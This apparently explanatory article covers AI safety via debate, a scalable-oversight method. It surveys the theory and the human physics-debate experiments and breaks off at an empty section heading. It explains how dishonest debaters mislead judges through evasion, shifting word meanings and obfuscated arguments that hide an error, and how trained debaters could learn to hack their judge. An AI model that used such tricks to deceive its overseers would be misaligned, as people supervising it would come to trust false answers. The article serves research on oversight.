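# Theory-first and empirical-first research on AI safety via debate

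## How AI safety via debate works, and two ways of researching it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems to answer honestly when the people supervising them cannot check the answers. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who is either a human or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict sets the debaters' rewards, and training makes each debater better at winning. Proponents hope that honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones, so that learning to win teaches a system to be honest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI.

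AI safety via debate is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. People can train a system by showing it what to do. If they cannot do the task themselves, they can often still rate the results, as with a robot learning a backflip. Ratings stop working when the rater cannot tell a good result from a bad one, for example because the flaw in a long proof is too subtle. A second AI could point out the flaw, but it could also invent one, so somebody has to answer its criticism, and that answer may be wrong too and need a reply. Debate turns this regress of criticisms and replies into a game.

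### The game

In its simplest form the 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

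The judge needs to be told what winning means, and the paper suggests the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters train by self-play. The same neural network can take both sides, as the Go program AlphaZero did, so each side always faces an opponent of about its own strength. Since human judges are slow and expensive, a model that predicts their verdicts can replace them in most debates.

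Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters pursue one line of argument rather than listing every consideration about beaches, prices and February weather. A debater who switches to another line, as Alice would by suddenly proposing Hawaii, has conceded the point and should lose.

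Replacing the zero-sum reward with one that rewards both debaters whenever both are honest would require a definition of honesty, which nobody has. Two debaters with a shared interest could also settle on a consistent set of lies. Unlike a school debating contest, the game doesn't assign anyone the false side. Much of the later work uses an asymmetric version in which one debater, the proposer, gives an answer and the other, the critic, attacks it. Several papers keep the names Alice and Bob for these roles.

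"AI safety via debate" (2018) states the central claim on which the method depends: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, the hope is that the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, that ordinary training methods can find this strategy, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as those trained with no safety measures.

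### Debate as a training method

The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate, giving the answer it would have opened one with. The user therefore doesn't have to watch two chatbots argue, as people often imagine when they hear of "getting AIs to debate". Because the training debates are meant to shape that opening answer, the natural measure of success is how often the trained model's answers are right.

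In inference-only debate, researchers have models argue without updating their weights and test whether the judge's verdicts improve. This takes much less compute than training, and most experiments so far have used it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a study of debate in 2026, notes that little public work uses debate as a reward signal.

The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose a judge is too easily swayed by confident language. Debaters that have never trained against this judge may seldom exploit that weakness, so the judge will look reliable. Training reinforces whatever wins, so over thousands of debates the debaters will tend to learn judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors. A test that includes training can also give a more favourable result for debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training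 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters from Google's Gemini family and found that the main benefit of debate emerged over the course of training, which an inference-only test would miss.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes continuing to run debates after training, without human judges, and trusting the first debater's output as long as the second raises no objection. The debaters would still have to learn to debate first, through self-play with human verdicts as the reward.

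### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that can do only polynomial-time computations, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then ask how hard a question this judge can settle with the debaters' help.

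The judge alone can settle the questions in the class P, which are those it can compute itself. If one AI can give the judge a piece of evidence x, the judge can also settle any question q whose answer is yes exactly when some x makes H(q, x) true. These questions form the class NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second AI can then reply with y, the first wins only by finding an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) to the formula and may allow the judge to settle harder questions.

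If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the reachable class is PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an exponential number of steps. The 2018 paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because a standard result already describes PSPACE by these alternating formulas, and each such formula is the statement that the first debater has a winning strategy.

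The paper's example is counting the primes below some enormous number, but the method works the same way on the numbers from 1 to 16, which include six primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to seven. Bob then says which half's count is wrong, and the process repeats on that half.

```
1–16: Alice claims 7 primes (true count 6)
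├── 1–8: claims 4 (true count 4)
└── 9–16: claims 3 (true count 2)          <- Bob challenges
    ├── 9–12: claims 1 (true count 1)
    └── 13–16: claims 2 (true count 1)     <- Bob challenges
        ├── 13–14: claims 1 (true count 1)
        └── 15–16: claims 1 (true count 0) <- Bob challenges
            ├── 15: claims it is prime     <- Bob challenges, judge checks
            └── 16: claims it is not prime
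```

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. During the debate, the judge checks four small sums and one number. The complete tree of claims, down to the individual numbers, has 31 entries, and the debate followed a single path through five of them. With 2^100 numbers instead of 16, the same debate would need 100 halvings, while a direct count would cover about 10^30 numbers.

One path is enough because Bob, who gains from finding the error, chose it. A path picked by coin flips would have ended at the false claim about 15 only one time in 16. Alice cannot hide the error elsewhere, because if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must also be wrong, and Bob can follow the wrong count down at every level. If she had said six and split honestly, every path would have ended in a true claim and Bob could not have won, so her best move is to tell the truth at the start.

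Bob must know which half is wrong, which is trivial for 16 numbers, but for 2^100 numbers he would have to do the counting himself. He can do so in the theorem because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later replaced the assumption of unlimited computing power with a more realistic one. They gave rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power, provided the honest debater can write out its reasoning in a form that people could in principle check. The hardest problem to solve has been the obfuscated argument, a false argument split into steps so that neither debater can feasibly find the faulty step.

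### Completeness, soundness and equilibrium

Theorists judge a set of debate rules, or protocol, by two properties, completeness and soundness. A protocol is complete if, when the claim is true, an honest proposer has a strategy that convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the critic does. It is sound if, when the claim is false, an honest critic has a strategy that keeps the judge's probability of accepting it to at most s, whatever the proposer does. In the 2023 definition, c is above one half and s is below it. The exact values matter little as long as there is a fixed gap between them, since one can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

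Either property is worthless alone. A judge who accepts everything gives perfect completeness, and a judge who rejects everything gives perfect soundness.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each debater, such that neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Training pushes each debater towards whatever beats the other, so if training settles anywhere, an equilibrium is the natural place. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads the proposer to answer almost all questions correctly. The definition covers every equilibrium because training might end up in a dishonest one if it exists. The paper's theorems use a variant, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one debater commits to a strategy first and the other then replies as well as it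 can.

All three definitions concern the game, and a game can have an honest equilibrium that training never reaches. The 2018 paper describes how this might happen. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to refute, forget how to refute them. Then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain that the theoretical literature has largely neglected how debaters learn. Most of it assumes that the debaters already know how the judge behaves, whereas real debaters have to learn what the judge accepts, one verdict at a time. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues are theorists themselves, and they propose a different kind of theorem to address this.

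### Theory first or experiments first

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues contains one theorem and one experiment. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw a digit that the judge could not see. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was a small neural network that had been trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels and was not trained further during the debates. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. If the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. A search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations, so the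 result, like the theorem, concerns near-optimal play and does not show how trained debaters would play.

The paper concludes that more theoretical and empirical work is needed, and that much of the needed work is empirical. Researchers have since disagreed about whether theory or experiments should come first.

The argument for putting theory first is that debate is meant for systems that do not exist yet. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in its 2025 research agenda that "pure empirics based on current models may be too weak for sufficient safety", and that full formal verification may be too hard to achieve. The team instead seeks asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it gets enough resources, such as data and training time. Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist,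 said in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that humans can debate for hours and trade hundreds of points, while current models lose accuracy after a couple of adversarial turns. Experiments with these models therefore cannot show how a long debate between much stronger systems would go, but researchers can study a mathematical model of such a debate. Resolution, the research organisation that Irving co-founded in 2026, also values proofs as a way to filter research directions, and holds that one proof is worth a thousand experiments.

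The argument for putting experiments first is that debate will run with particular models and a particular judge, and what goes wrong depends on their weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them, and that balancing the game takes care and iteration. In their case, a word limit on the critic worked. A rule like that is much easier to find by running the game than by proving things about an idealised version. Arcadia Alignment wants to build an open, empirical science of debate training, in which researchers test many protocols cheaply before paying for a full training run. Experiments have also revealed problems that theorists had missed. Irving himself told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments first appeared in debates between people and were described mathematically afterwards.

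The theory-first and empirical-first positions have much in common. UK AISI's agenda lists seven empirical problems the team wants solved, starting with running debates between people or current AI systems to check that the game works at all. The team also grants that theoretical protocols are useless without efficient implementations. Resolution plans both theoretical and empirical projects, and its founders call debate useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria. On the empirical side, Kenton and colleagues take their zero-sum game from the 2018 proposal and present their results as evidence that it is feasible. The two sides differ in emphasis. They disagree about how much anyone can learn about later models from experiments on today's, and how much a theorem is worth before someone has tested its assumptions.

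Some researchers have also done both kinds of work. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind is the first author of the papers that proved the 2023 and 2025 theorems, and he co-wrote the 2026 Gemini study. Irving and Georgios Piliouras, the 2023 paper's third author, were also at Google DeepMind when that paper appeared. Rohin Shah and Harri Edwards, both thanked in the 2018 paper for their comments, co-wrote the Gemini study.

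## The human debate experiments that found obfuscated arguments

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so Irving, Christiano and Amodei asked for experiments with people. A team at OpenAI, whose four main researchers included Irving, took this up in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the experiments in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. People who understood physics played the role of the powerful AI systems, and people who knew little physics judged them.

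The reasoning was that a layperson supervising a physicist is much like a person supervising a very capable AI. If you pay the physicist based on how good the answers look to the layperson, you reward lazy and wrong answers. Rules that solve this problem for physicists might also work for training AI. If no rules solve it, training AI this way will probably be hard too.

### Physics puzzles and lay judges

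The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little calculation. In one favourite, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked, and the judge had to pick the right one.

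At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the debates by reading the transcripts. The plan was to compare their accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, which spoiled the data. But even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the truth.

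So the team dropped the statistics and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. The researchers then ran debates mostly among themselves, worked out how the dishonest debater was winning, changed the rules and repeated the process.

In 2020, the experiments again used outside judges, recruited through a service called Positly. To qualify, judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. That August, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to break the protocol and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. If the protocol held up in a pilot, Barnes planned to bring in more people or offer prizes to dishonest debaters who won.

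### The liar's tricks and the rules that answered them

The simplest trick was to evade questions. In one debate, the honest player asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. To avoid answering, the dishonest player asked what "density varying" meant and added a question of their own. In an unstructured conversation, the judge soon loses track of which questions are still unanswered.

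The team replaced free conversation with rounds in which both debaters made two to four short claims and objected to each other's. Each new round covered only one disputed objection from the round before, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. Someone had to choose which objection to pursue. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to follow up. The debaters can, but a liar who can choose freely will keep steering the debate towards something trivial. A later rule took a little off a debater's score each time they chose. An honest debater regains those points by exposing the mistake, while a liar facing an honest argument has no mistake to find and keeps losing points.

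Structured rounds made it easier to use a different trick, switching between two senses of a term. Suppose the liar argues that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. More of the ice is now under water, but a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing air barely changes the weight, so the water level stays put. The liar uses "the iceberg" to mean only the ice if the honest debater disputes that displacement increases, and the ice and the air together if the honest debater disputes that the water spills over. Each round covers only one of these disputes, and explaining the switch takes more than 250 characters.

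Cross-examination was meant to address this ambiguity. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement, for example by asking whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, one of the dishonest debater's claims is false under that meaning, and the honest debater attacks that claim. If its answers are inconsistent, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

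The team could not save a copy of a human debater, as is easy with an AI model, so it used substitutes. For example, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the statement in question answered in the debater's place.

Cross-examination came partly from theory. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Barnes recalled wanting debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many for this to work. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism for a complexity class. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that doesn't know what came later. In the idealised model, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, the questions whose yes answers have checkable proofs of up to exponential length.

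The team also let debaters argue about which answer a set of claims supported, because a liar could arrange true claims to suggest something false. Rewarding debaters for winning also encouraged overconfidence in their probability estimates. If the honest estimate for a claim is 98% and the liar says 99.99%, the liar's estimate looks better 98% of the time. The team therefore switched to a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by giving their true estimate.

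### An error that neither debater can find

One failure remained after all of this. It first appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, to argue that the distances were unequal. The honest side was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

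In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* that a liar could often produce this situation on purpose. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a challenge to code-breakers, which is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that factors exist.

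Suppose Alice claims the number has no factors. If a number has factors, at least one is no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 1,024 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. She sets the boundaries so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. Only one of her 1,024 claims is false.

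Bob has to say which one is false. To know that, he would have to factor the number, which he can't feasibly do. Alice can't either, so she doesn't know where her own error is. Bob can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Ten rounds of halving give him the same chance, because he has an even chance of going the right way each time and (1/2)^10 is 1/1,024. After twenty rounds, his chance is below one in a million. The debate about counting primes had the same tree of claims, but in that debate Bob could do the counting.

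Bob can truthfully say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic fails to locate an error, the debate loses soundness, because Alice wins with her false claim 1,023 times out of 1,024. If the judge rejects arguments because the critic insists on a hidden error, long correct arguments fail too, and the debate loses completeness.

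Barnes and Christiano didn't expect factoring itself to fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof behind a primality test is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. But they worried that the trick is general. In formal logic, a liar can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, and nobody knows which. A similar split turns the two claims into four, only one of them false, and the liar can keep splitting for as long as they like.

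In a debate held in ordinary language, the liar looks for a sub-claim that an honest debater might plausibly make, and that has about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong. The liar asserts it, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Barnes and Christiano could, as far as they could tell, build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look different enough to be reassuring. One honest argument already had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and at the ends of its branches the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is a demanding standard for a layperson.

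Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them and concluded that someone could get good at it with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a stronger claim in their paper on prover-estimator debate, that obfuscation "emerged naturally" and is a likely outcome in some settings. The experiments support the view that obfuscated arguments exist for ordinary physics questions, but they give little idea of how often a dishonest debater would win with one, or whether debaters would learn to use them in training.

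### Why unlimited computing power mattered

The 2018 theorem remains true, since a Bob with unlimited computing power can factor RSA-2048 and name the range. Nobody expected real debaters to have that much power, but the team had hoped that the theorem would still be a good guide. A trained model might have internal shortcuts for problems whose full human-readable argument would be exponentially long, and in a debate it would then unpack only the small part under dispute.

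Barnes and Christiano now called this hope overly optimistic. A debater can use a shortcut to learn that an answer is wrong and still not know where someone else's argument for that answer fails. Barnes got the right answer about the pipes by thinking about perpetual motion, but this didn't help in finding the flaw in the Bernoulli argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computations, one can trust only answers to questions in the complexity class MA. For these questions, one AI can write out an entire proof of polynomial length and a judge, who may flip coins, can check it. This is a large loss, because it excludes the exponentially large argument trees of PSPACE and NEXP. Debate can still handle arguments that are small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. For example, if an argument with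 1,024 steps fails only when at least 100 of them are false, then checking one random step of a failed argument has at least about a one in ten chance of finding a false one. Prover-estimator debate later built on a related notion of robustness.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the first theoretical answer in 2023. They called their approach doubly-efficient debate because it is cheap for both the honest debater and the judge. In its basic form it has three steps:

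1. Alice writes out her whole argument, with every step in a form that a person could check.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

Bob no longer has to guess. If the argument has 1,024 written steps, he checks them all and finds the false one. Alice can't use her trick with the ranges, because a person can't directly check that a vast range contains no factor. She would have to write out a division for every candidate, which would take more lines than any computer could produce.

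For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs computing time of order T log T, only slightly more than the task itself takes. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, regardless of T. Because the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, the central claim of the 2018 paper becomes provable for tasks that fit the model. The model assumes, among other things, that the debaters can accurately predict what a human would say about each step.

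Human judgements are also noisy, and the paper's main theorem allows for this. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges that step, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

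Small errors in such probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore includes a number K, which measures how much the final answer can shift when the individual judgements shift slightly. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol no longer reduces human work once K reaches about the square root of T. The fixed number of judgements can also be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, a single challenged step takes roughly 20 million samples of human judgement even when K is 1. The theorem describes how the required work grows with the length of the task, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the total amount.

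The need to write out the whole argument matters more for the original hope, because recursive debate, in which each round examines one disputed claim, was attractive for avoiding that work. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Alice to a programmer who must document every piece of a large code change so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.

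*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the doubly-efficient paper, describes the problem with bringing back recursion. Suppose an AI can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each taking 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. With recursion, Alice would write her 1,000 steps, Bob would pick one, and Alice would explain only that one, for a total of 2,000. This works if Bob can tell which of the 1,000 steps is false. But Alice may choose steps whose truth neither debater knows and get exactly one of them wrong. Bob then has to check all the explanations, which again total a million steps.

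The follow-up also explores a possible defence. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. Bob knows the answer, so if Alice bluffs, he can expose her. This works only if Bob can make up problems that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. He can do so for factoring, but the post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, where it is hard to produce even one suitable problem together with its solution.

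In slides for a 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments under future work. Other theorists have since asked whether a guarantee of this type needs two debaters, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly-efficient protocols with a single AI.

### What each camp can take from it

Someone who favours experiments can fairly say that playing the game exposed the problem. Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with warning, years before their post, that playing well might be computationally intractable. But it took people debating icebergs and water pipes to show that a liar could exploit this with ordinary claims about physics, and not only with cryptography. The team also improved its rules by running the game, as Kenton and colleagues later did with their word limit.

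Someone who favours theory can answer that changing the rules stopped working once debaters used obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that new rules had dealt with ambiguity and evasion, but that obfuscation needed a completely different approach. Theorists used complexity theory to explain why, showing how much the 2018 result depended on the debaters' computing power. They then produced rules under which debaters can't hide an error, and stated precisely what those rules give up. Barnes was arguably too pessimistic about new rules, since prover-estimator debate is itself a change of rules and recovers part of what was lost. But theorists found it by working on a formal statement of the problem, and it is hard to see how more debates on *Thinking Physics* questions would have led to it.

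The human experiments may be a poor guide to what experiments with today's models can find. The players in 2019 and 2020 understood the physics and tried hard to deceive a judge who didn't. Most later experiments have been inference-only, and critics doubt they could have detected an obfuscated argument at all.

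## Proving that honest debaters win: prover-estimator debate and its successor

Under the earlier recursive rules, a critic loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to name the false step. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, in which the critic, Bob, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. His opponent, Alice, then has to show that his estimates are wrong. If neither of them can find the false step, Bob wins.

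### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into sub-claims. A rule agreed in advance determines whether the claim holds, given which sub-claims are true.
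3. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability. He takes them in order, and each probability may depend on whether the earlier sub-claims are true.
4. A computer draws "true" or "false" for each sub-claim from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. On average, the result should match his earlier probability for the whole claim. Alice gains if it is off in the direction she named and loses if it is off in the other direction.
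5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the players return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the current claim. Alice gains if Bob's probability for it was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the other direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each gain or loss is the size of Bob's error multiplied by a stake that grows from round to round. At the start, Alice also gets a small reward if her answer matches a yes or no drawn from Bob's first probability. When Bob's probabilities are accurate, she can expect only this reward, and she gets more of it the more often she answers correctly.

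In a version of the factoring example with four ranges instead of 1,024, exactly one of Alice's four claims is false, and as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely to be the false one.

Bob has run a primality test, so he gives the main claim a probability of 0. He gives the first sub-claim 3/4, the second 2/3 if the first is true, the third 1/2 if the first two are true, and the fourth 0 if the first three are true. The chance that all four are true is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0, which agrees with his estimate for the main claim. Taken on its own, each sub-claim has a probability of 3/4.

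Alice now has to pick a range and say which way Bob's 3/4 is wrong. Suppose she says it is too high, and a human could check the range at once. One time in four the range contains the factor, and she gains 3/4 of the stake. Three times in four it doesn't, and she loses 1/4 of the stake. Her average gain is therefore zero. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is, and she knows no more about that than Bob does.

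### Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth

Bob can do something similar against every dishonest strategy. The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. Bob's probabilities can be wrong as long as Alice, with the computing power she has, can't tell answers drawn from them apart from the true answers, except by some small margin δ.

To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice has a test that separates his probabilities from the truth by more than δ, they shift his probabilities slightly to reduce this systematic error, and they repeat this until no such test is left. By a standard theorem, the number of steps is at most proportional to 1/δ². Each step reuses one of Alice's tests, so the finished Bob is a program that calls Alice a limited number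 of times. He needs more computing power than she does, but how much more doesn't depend on how hard her sub-claims are.

Nobody can carry out this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a good Bob of modest size exists, and training has to find him. Whether his size stays modest depends on how many sub-claims Alice uses. Bob has to spread his probabilities over every combination of true and false sub-claims, and his size grows at least as fast as 2^(2q) for q sub-claims. That factor is about a million for ten sub-claims and has 60 digits for 99. The theorem therefore requires Alice to split each claim into only a few parts.

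*Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post explaining the protocol (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), compares Bob to someone reviewing a change to a program whose logic all sits in one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the person who wrote it probably can't either. Under these rules, the reviewer can give the code a low probability of being correct.

### What an honest prover needs

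This power to doubt without giving a reason can also hurt an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime, and Alice truthfully claims that each of 1,024 ranges contains no factor. Bob dishonestly gives the main claim a probability of 0. He can make this look consistent by claiming that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. Each of his sub-claim probabilities is then off by only 1/1,024, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging one of them, even though his probability for the main claim is off by 1.

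The theorem rules this out by assuming stability. An argument is stable with factor ρ if errors of at most ε in Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims always lead to an error of at most ρε in the probability they imply for the main claim. An argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps has a ρ of 1,024.

With a small ρ, Bob loses more by lying than he gains. Suppose ρ is 4, and Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0, an error of 1. To look consistent, he has to be off by at least 1/4 on some sub-claim. Alice picks that one, and in the next round he has to be off by at least 1/16 somewhere. The stakes grow by a factor of 4 per round, offsetting the shrinking error. If Bob gives up the lie partway, his new estimates contradict his old ones and Alice is rewarded. If he keeps lying, the human judge exposes the lie in the last round. Either way, he loses about four times what he first gained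 from the lie.

The main theorem of the first preprint used an incorrect definition of stability, which a July 2026 version corrected about a year after the paper became public. The original definition required errors to shrink as they passed from the sub-claims to the claim. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ and allows for Bob arranging his errors so that several sub-claims fail together.

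Scientists already check for something like stability. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, they drop one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Mathematical proofs are very unstable in this sense, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for the rest.

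They also show how to make an argument stable. If every claim has enough independent evidence behind it, Alice can rest each conclusion on a majority of the evidence, so that a few errors don't matter. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, so ten studies that use the same faulty dataset count as ten votes. According to the paper, stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. The paper adds that safety does depend on independence when stability comes from voting. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

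The theorem also assumes that Alice can correctly answer every sub-claim in her honest argument, as well as the main question. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an AI that knows an answer but can't break it down into things it also knows. In a comment on the post, Irving explained that without this condition, an algebraic trick could always produce plenty of "independent evidence" using sub-claims that nobody can answer.

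Bob must be able to do whatever Alice can. Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models, and that Bob could be given access to Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against, and the guarantee fails.

The human judge has to be right about the last claim too. A third commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as those who tend to find negative claims improbable. Irving agreed that this could make the scheme unsafe, even if people followed every branch of the argument and not just one.

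Under these assumptions, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the largest stake in a debate with d rounds, however powerful Bob is. For any Alice, some Bob can limit her expected reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, so an Alice who is right 60% of the time gets about 60% of what an honest one gets. At equilibrium, if the assumptions about stability and about Alice's knowledge each fail on 1% of questions, Alice answers fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly.

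Training has to get very close to equilibrium for this to hold. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice's reward is 1/256 of the largest stake, and the 5% figure requires that neither player can gain more than about 1/25,600 by changing strategy. Alice's average reward is a useful check on whether training has worked, since it falls below a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments. The check is only informative if Bob has learned to exploit her mistakes.

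### Barnes's objection

Barnes commented that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen them as a completeness problem, since a judge who rejects every suspicious argument also rejects long honest ones.

The proof behind a primality test is one of those honest arguments. It is unstable because a single false lemma would invalidate it, although debaters who understand the mathematics could quickly find such a lemma. Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes such arguments from obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate doesn't, because Bob can assign a little doubt to every step in both.

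How much this matters depends on how many questions have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their paper doesn't settle this. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might just have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote UK AISI's research agenda, proposed a way to find out. Two debaters argue over whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem. They can see the proof, but the judge can't. A liar can describe a different valid proof, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence for that.

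Barnes was more excited about experiments than pure theory, but thought work combining the two could help. The next advance was another theorem.

### Letting the critic object to a fragile argument

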